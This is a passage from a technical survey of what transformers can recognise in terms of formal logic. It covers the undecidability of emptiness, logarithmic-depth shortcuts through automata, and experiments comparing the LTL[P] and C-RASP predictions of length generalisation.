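Transformers with soft attention and rounding everywhere also match LTL[P]. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that such a network has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size, and that the shortest string satisfying an LTL[P] formula is at most polynomially long in the formula's size. A network that accepts at least one string therefore accepts one of at most exponential length. The language of strings with at least 2ᵖ a's shows that this bound is the best possible. A small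 network of this kind cannot check the doubly exponential counter, so the proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues does not apply to it. They leave the succinctness of soft attention open.

If attention does not round its sums, no algorithm can decide emptiness, even for networks with two layers. The same paper proves this through C-RASP, which can express multiplication by the arrangement of tokens. For example, the string

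xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY

(without the spaces) has two x's, three y's and six z's, and so represents 2 · 3 = 6. To force this pattern, a program checks that y and Y alternate and that the other tokens are in the right places. It also checks that the number of z's exceeds the number of Z's by the number of x's at every y, and that the two counts are equal at every Y. Other strings can represent additions and constants. A program that checks such strings joined together, and requires each variable to have the same count throughout, accepts some string exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for all such equations.

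It follows that no algorithm can decide equivalence either. An algorithm also cannot compute, from a limit on the size of two such networks, an input length within which any difference between them must appear. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) extends the undecidability to a very simple model without positional encodings or a mask.

Capping the input length makes emptiness decidable for every kind of transformer, since there are only finitely many strings to test. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is still hard, and its complexity depends on how the cap N is written. If N is written as a string of N marks, emptiness is NP-complete for sufficiently expressive encoders. If N is written in binary, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, because N can be exponentially larger than its description.

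| Model | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, future mask, rightmost rule | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention, future mask, leftmost rule | in NEXP |
| Unmasked encoder, fixed number of bits, periodic positional encodings | in NEXP |
| Expressive encoder, inputs up to length N | NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how N is written |
| Average hard attention, logarithmic precision, suitable positional encodings | undecidable |
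| Soft attention with exact sums, future mask, two layers | undecidable |

### Shortcuts through a given automaton

A network with T layers can compute an automaton's state after every token, on strings of up to T tokens, by imitating one transition per layer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, looked for much shallower networks. They call a series of networks a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. They also look for widths that grow at most polynomially with T, to exclude networks that memorise every string.

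Logarithmic depth is enough to simulate every finite automaton because a network can combine the effects of tokens in parallel, like the NC¹ circuits described earlier. After r rounds, every position can hold the combined effect of the last 2ʳ tokens. In the next round, each position fetches the effect held 2ʳ positions back and composes it with its own, which doubles the number of tokens covered.

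The table shows this for the running example on the string bacb. An entry such as (1, 2, 2) lists the states the automaton reaches from states 0, 1 and 2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | c | b |
| Effect of the token | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Effect of the last two tokens | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Effect of the last four tokens | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
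| State, starting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Twenty rounds cover a million tokens. For an automaton with |Q| states, the construction needs vectors of length on the order of |Q| and feedforward networks of width on the order of |Q|². It therefore reduces depth but does not compress an automaton with very many states.

Many automata need even less depth. Krohn and Rhodes proved that an automaton can be broken into simple parts, and Liu and colleagues use this theorem to show that a depth independent of T is enough when these parts are only flip-flops and counters that wrap around. Parity takes a single layer, in which attention counts the 1s and the feedforward network looks up whether the count is odd. The look-up table makes the network grow with T, so this result is consistent with the proofs that fixed networks cannot recognise parity.

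For the remaining automata, such as the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, a constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width and logarithmic precision would imply that TC⁰ equals NC¹.

Some automata have shallower shortcuts than the general theorem provides. In one example, n states form a line, and each token moves the automaton one step left or right, or leaves it in place if it is already at that end. Two layers are enough for every n and every sequence length T, because the network can find the last time the automaton was at either end and add up the moves since then.

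### One network whose depth grows with the input

Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction requires different weights for different lengths. Brösamle and Eckstein note that its query and key matrices must grow roughly in proportion to T log T for soft attention to select a single position. Their version avoids this by using the binary positions described earlier.

In their paper on depth, Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every input length n. Their network repeats one block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine final layers. A million tokens thus take 169 layers but only 17 sets of layer weights. If each layer may have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 85 for a million tokens. The model uses average hard attention, and its precision also has to grow in proportion to log n.

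Since the same block runs in every round, it has to compute which positions should combine their results in that round. For this, Merrill and Sabharwal show how attention can divide whole numbers. To divide 14 by 4, for example, position 14 finds the nearest multiple of 4 at or before it, which is 12, and copies the quotient 3 stored there. It then counts the positions up to 14 with the same quotient, leaving out 12. These are 13 and 14, so the remainder is 2. The block must also erase its intermediate results, because the residual connection would otherwise carry them into the next round.

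The doubling method can also decide whether a graph has a path between two vertices. If the network has recorded all pairs joined by a path of at most 2ʳ edges, it can find those joined by at most 2ʳ⁺¹ by looking for a vertex in between. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. However, for a graph with n vertices, the construction adds n³ blank padding tokens to the input to hold intermediate results. That is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the number of tokens becomes the limit long before the number of layers does.

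*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends the logarithmic-depth result from regular languages to context-free languages, which include balanced brackets with unlimited nesting. The construction also needs many padding tokens, but fewer suffice if the grammar gives each string at most one structure.

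## Whether trained transformers follow the logical predictions

A theorem that a transformer can recognise a language guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. An impossibility theorem also applies to trained networks, but it concerns strings of every length, and an experiment can test only some of them.

Researchers usually compromise by testing length generalisation, which means checking whether a network is correct on strings longer than any it saw in training. High accuracy on new strings of familiar lengths proves little, since a network can fit them with a rule that fails on slightly longer ones. A network that stays correct at ten times the training length has probably found a rule that does not depend on length.

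When a trained transformer fails to recognise a language, there may be no weights that would let it do so, training may not have found them, or the training data may not have contained enough information. To rule out the last cause, researchers often train a different kind of network on the same data as a control.

### Twelve languages

Li and Cotterell tested their match between transformers and LTL[P] on five languages that LTL[P] can define and seven that it cannot. They trained the kind of transformer that their theorem describes, with soft attention, strict future masking and no positional encodings. It had five layers and vectors of length 64. Training strings had at most 40 tokens and test strings had 41 to 500, with 512 test strings for each length. They trained on each language fifteen times, once for each combination of five random seeds and three learning rates. They counted a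 language as learned if at least one run classified every test string correctly.

The control was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of recurrent network. Its best run reached 100% on all twelve languages, so the table gives only its mean.

| Language | In LTL[P] | Best run (%) | Mean (%) | LSTM mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | no | 83.3 | 53.6 | 86.9 |
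| Parity | no | 52.1 | 50.6 | 100.0 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | no | 83.4 | 64.2 | 99.3 |
| Copies of ab | no | 87.7 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| Adjacent ab | no | 62.1 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| Last-a condition | no | 90.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| Last token is b | no | 64.8 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| An a before some b | yes | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Contains an a | yes | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| First-a condition, two steps | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
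| First-a condition | yes | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| First token is b | yes | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The first-a condition requires an a, with no token x before the first a and no token y after it. The last-a condition mirrors it, requiring the same of the last a. Only the first-a condition has a partially ordered automaton, although the two look equally hard.

The best runs separate the languages exactly as the theorem predicts, but training can miss even a simple solution. "Contains an a" has the shortest possible formula, P a, yet the average run got 11% of the test strings wrong. The strings in this language had exactly one a, so attention had to detect a single token among up to 500.

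### Rounding does not explain the failures

The proof that these transformers cannot go beyond LTL[P] relies on the effects of rounding on long strings. Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, and they note that none of their strings was long enough for evenly spread attention weights to round to zero.

The theorem therefore does not rule out success on the tested lengths. The C-RASP program for copies of ab needs only two levels of counting, and a 32-bit transformer can count to 500 without error, so weights that handle every test string should exist within five layers, but training did not produce them. The agreement with LTL[P] thus comes from how transformers learn, and the proof does not explain it.

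One plausible reason is that the signal shrinks as strings grow. Suppose a head averages +1 for each a and −1 for each b. In a string made of repeated ab, the average is zero, and changing one token shifts it by 2/n, where n is the string's length. The shift is 0.05 at 40 tokens and 0.004 at 500. A network that treats any average less than 0.02 away from zero as zero would detect the changed token in training but miss it in any string of more than 100 tokens.

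### Looking for the automaton's states

Li and Cotterell also trained language models on three of the languages. A predicted token counted as correct if the language's automaton allowed it next. The best run reached 100% on both first-a languages and 98.3% on the last-a language. High scores are easier to reach on this measure than when judging whole strings, since many tokens are easy to predict.

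To test whether the models kept track of the automaton's state, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the network's internal vectors. They joined the outputs of all the attention and feedforward steps at a position into one long vector. The probe reduced this vector to two numbers with a linear map and predicted the state from those.

The states formed separate regions that straight lines could divide for the first-a languages, but they overlapped for the last-a condition, and a non-linear probe could not separate them perfectly either. The last-a condition is best compared with the two-step first-a condition, because both automata have three states. A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

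### Depth

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* also tests its prediction that k layers are enough for next-token prediction in strings of k + 2 alternating blocks, but not of k + 3. The networks had 1 to 10 layers, and the strings had 3 to 12 blocks. The table gives the accuracy on either side of the predicted limit.

| Layers (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
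| k + 2 blocks (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 62 |
| k + 3 blocks (%) | 22 | 51 | 37 | 49 | 75 | 66 | 77 | 31 | 27 | not tested |

The limit is sharp for shallow networks. Deeper ones train less reliably even where the theorem guarantees a solution, as the 62% for ten layers shows. All these languages are also definable in LTL[P], so the experiment tests the prediction about depth but does not help choose between the two logics.

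### Attention windows

In their 2026 paper on local attention, Li and Cotterell kept the same training and test lengths and compared three designs, in which the eight heads were all global, all windowed, or half of each. Besides accuracy, they recorded the longest perfect length, up to which a run made no mistakes. The table gives this length for the best run of each design without positional encodings.

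| Language | Global only | Window of 1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An a before some b | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| First token is a | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Last token is a | 74 | 500 | 500 |
| Last two tokens are ab | 64 | 500 | 500 |
| Adjacent ab | 85 | 0 | 500 |
| Copies of ab | 132 | 0 | 500 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 320 | 0 | 126 |
| A last-a condition | 100 | 0 | 114 |

Each design reached length 500 on exactly the languages that its logic can define. Accuracy alone would have made this result less clear. On the last-a condition, for example, the best model with both kinds of head had an accuracy that rounded to 100.0%, although it made its first mistake soon after length 114.

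Models with wider windows did worse, also as predicted. On the "last token is a" task, models whose heads all had a window of 2 stopped being perfect at 42 tokens, and those with a window of 4 stayed perfect up to 172 tokens at best.

One result casts doubt on the test strings for the bracket language. Models with rotary encodings and only window heads, each with a window of 4, scored perfectly up to length 500 in every run. Five such layers can pass information across at most 20 tokens, so on longer strings these models must have worked out the answer from the ending alone. Copies of ab is a better test, because models with only window heads never scored above 59% on it.

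### Position encodings

Ordinary position encodings did not make up for missing window heads. With conventional rotary encodings, the best global-only model fell from 97.2% to 61.3% on copies of ab, and with sinusoidal encodings it fell to 51.1%. Rotary encodings did help models with only window heads, and those with windows of 2 or 4 became perfect on "last token is a". This fits the theorem that a head can pick out the previous token in a wider window if it has suitable position information.

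Jerad and colleagues tested rotary encodings whose rotations repeat exactly, again training on up to 40 tokens and testing on 41 to 500. They proved that such encodings make both even length and copies of ab definable. With periods chosen to suit the language, the best runs scored 100% on both up to length 500. Without encodings, the best scores were 50% on even length and 96% on copies of ab. Conventional rotary encodings failed on both languages, even when the researchers varied the constant that sets the rotation speeds across 24 orders of magnitude.

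Periodic sines and cosines added to the embedding have the same expressive power in theory, but the trained models scored only 50% on both languages. A theorem shows that suitable weights exist, so training failed to find them. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers may overwrite position information more easily when it is part of the vectors.

Conventional rotary encodings also involved a trade-off. On "last token is a", they lengthened the average perfect range for six of the seven constants tested. On "first token is a", they shortened it for all seven, from 470 tokens without encodings to between 147 and 403. The usual constant, 10,000, gave the shortest average range on both languages.

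### The C-RASP hypothesis

Xinting Huang and colleagues proposed a rival prediction in 2025, that transformers generalise to longer inputs on the languages that C-RASP can define. They proved that an idealised learner does so, and their experiments suggested that real transformers fail on other languages. C-RASP can define every language that LTL[P] can, and more, so the two predictions conflict on the languages that C-RASP can define but LTL[P] cannot.

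Testing the hypothesis requires knowing which languages C-RASP can define. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) settled this for regular languages in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. C-RASP can define a regular language exactly when its automaton can be built by stacking automata for brackets of bounded depth, with each automaton's state feeding into the next.

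The paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether a language is in C-RASP in time polynomial in the size of the language's monoid. The algorithm repeatedly searches for an integer counter that stays bounded while the automaton moves among states that can reach one another, and that separates states earlier counters did not. The language is in C-RASP if these counters eventually separate all the states. For copies of ab, three stacked counters are enough.

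A simpler condition rules out many languages. A language is not in C-RASP if its automaton contains a flip-flop, meaning two states and two strings such that one string takes both states to the first and the other takes both to the second. The automaton for "two a's in a row" contains one, because from either of its first two states, b leads to the start and ba leads to the state after a single a. C-RASP therefore cannot define that language, as Yang and Chiang suspected.

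The theory separates languages that look almost alike. The language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa is in C-RASP, but the language built from ab and aabb is not. The reason lies in the running total of a's minus b's. In the first language, every block that takes the total below zero reaches −2 exactly once, so a program can check that the number of such blocks equals the number of times the total reaches −2. In the second, some blocks reach 2 and others do not. The invalid string ab aababb reaches 2 twice, and so does the valid string aabb aabb, so this count does not distinguish them. Full LTL can define both languages and LTL[P] can define neither, but trained transformers performed very differently on the two.

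Yang and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, without position encodings, on 125 regular languages. Training strings had at most 50 tokens and test strings up to 500. The models had to output the automaton's state after every token instead of a single answer at the end. Separators between the tokens prevented the models from reading the latest token directly.

For each language, the researchers tried 54 combinations of depth, width, number of heads and learning rate, and 24 more if none was perfect at the training lengths. They kept the combination that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping once five runs were perfect at the training lengths.

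Transformers kept near-perfect accuracy well beyond 50 tokens on languages in C-RASP, while their accuracy on the other languages soon collapsed. Choosing models by their test results makes the successes look better than they are, but it also makes the failures more convincing, since the models for languages outside C-RASP were chosen the same way.

### Where the two predictions differ

The C-RASP and LTL[P] predictions differ on three of the twelve languages in the first experiment: copies of ab, brackets nested at most two deep, and equal numbers of a's and b's in two blocks. All three are in C-RASP but not in LTL[P]. The best runs on these languages scored between 83% and 88%, which is evidence against the C-RASP hypothesis if it requires perfect accuracy.

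The later experiment on attention windows gives more detailed results. The table lists the average longest length at which the experiment's global-only models without encodings were perfectly accurate. These models were trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens.

| Language | In LTL[P] | In C-RASP | Average longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|---|
| An a before some b | yes | yes | 459 |
| First token is a | yes | yes | 359 |
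| Brackets nested at most two deep | no | yes | 137 |
| Copies of ab | no | yes | 81 |
| A last-a condition | no | no | 65 |
| Adjacent ab | no | no | 61 |
| Last token is a | no | no | 53 |
| Last two tokens are ab | no | no | 51 |

Results on the languages where the predictions disagree fall between those for the other two groups. LTL[P] predicts which languages a model can learn without any errors up to 500 tokens, and C-RASP predicts which ones it learns noticeably better than the rest. However, the gap between copies of ab and the last-a condition is small, and the revealing endings may partly explain the figure for brackets.

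Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines success. Yang and colleagues require almost no loss of accuracy beyond twice the training length. The best run on copies of ab was perfect up to 132 tokens after training on 40, so it would pass. The best runs on the last-a condition and adjacent ab, perfect up to 100 and 85 tokens, would also narrowly pass, so the threshold does not separate the groups cleanly.

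The tasks also differ. A network trained to name the state after every token gets feedback at each step, while one trained to accept or reject whole strings gets one bit per string. Nobody has yet varied the task, the success criterion and the search for good settings one at a time on the same languages, which would show how much each contributes.

### Definable languages that are still hard to learn

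Bounded parity, the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them, is a problem for both hypotheses. For any fixed k, LTL[P] can define this language by listing the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on, but transformers fail to generalise on it even for moderate values such as k = 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this by formula size in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. They use a fragment called C-RASP₊, which can compare sums of counts with constants but cannot compare one count with another. It defines the same languages as LTL[P], often with much shorter formulas. For example, "at least 1,000 a's" takes 1,000 nested P's in LTL[P] but only one count in C-RASP₊. In experiments, one layer is enough for this language.

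They prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest C-RASP₊ formula. Earlier results gave a doubly exponential bound. The proof shows that if two small formulas define different languages, some string that separates them has a short description of the form "repeat this piece so many times", with the number in binary. The argument has three steps:

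1. Turn the difference between the formulas into an automaton with counters.
2. Take any string that it accepts and cut out all the loops in its run.
3. Put back a small selection of loops, each repeated as often as necessary to make the counters come out right.

There are at most exponentially many short descriptions, so a sample that contains every string they describe is enough.

A formula for "more than k a's" needs only about log k symbols because k is written in binary, so the bound is polynomial in k. The formula for bounded parity contains a list of about k/2 entries, which makes the bound exponential in k. In the experiments, models generalised almost perfectly on "more than k a's" and failed on bounded parity. This failure is consistent with the bound, but the bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that training must fail.

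The five LTL[P] languages in the first experiment all have very short formulas, so perfect scores on them do not show that transformers can learn every language LTL[P] can define. The language "copies of ab" is outside C-RASP₊, and Zetzsche and colleagues leave open whether a larger fragment with similar bounds includes it.

### Longer strings or more strings

Henry and colleagues ask how the number of training strings trades off against their length. They consider a learner that picks weights at random until it finds a set that fits all the examples. This is a simplified model of training, which also tends to find solutions that many settings of the weights produce.

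Suppose the learner has seen N random strings of up to K tokens, over an alphabet of s symbols. Let C be the length at which any difference between the learned network and the correct one must show up. With high probability, the error rate on longer random strings is then at most

(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K))

B depends on the sizes of the two networks, the number format and the required confidence. The factor a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. It appears because an automaton compares the two networks, and each random token has a probability of at least 1/s of moving this automaton to a new state, until it reaches a state it can never leave.

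With two symbols and C = 10, the values are:

| Longest training string (K) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(K) | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.9997 |

Increasing string length from 10 to 20 tokens reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, while going from 20 to 40 reduces it by less than half. Below 10 tokens there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. In the experiments too, for a fixed total number of training tokens, fewer and longer strings could work much better than many short ones.

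### From small models to large ones

All these models learned one artificial language at a time from labelled examples, whereas a large pretrained model learns from ordinary text and code. When asked to follow a rule, the large model has to work out the rule from the request, and it can write intermediate steps before it answers. These steps remove some of the limits that the experiments test, so a large model that succeeds by using them would not contradict the predictions based on LTL[P] or C-RASP. A comparable test would have to make the model answer without writing intermediate steps.

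The skills involved matter in practice. Yang and colleagues mention matching brackets in structured output such as JSON, and tracking the state of a workflow when a model acts as an agent. They also say that transformers fail to generalise outside C-RASP, citing a 2025 study by Mayank Jobanputra and colleagues on whether pretraining changes what the architecture can do.

Li and Cotterell ran one small test on natural language, training models with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers and 12 heads) from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Models that combined global heads with heads of window 1 did best under all three position encodings tested, lowering perplexity by 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5 compared with global heads alone.

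This result agrees with the theory's ranking of the designs, but it is weak evidence for the logics. Neighbouring words help predict text regardless of what a network can recognise in principle, and models with only window heads sometimes beat those with only global heads. Li and Cotterell describe the test as a sanity check and warn that larger models, longer training or other data could change the results.

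Differences in position encoding make it even harder to extend these findings to large models. Theory and training agree most clearly for models without position encodings, but most current language models use conventional rotary encodings.
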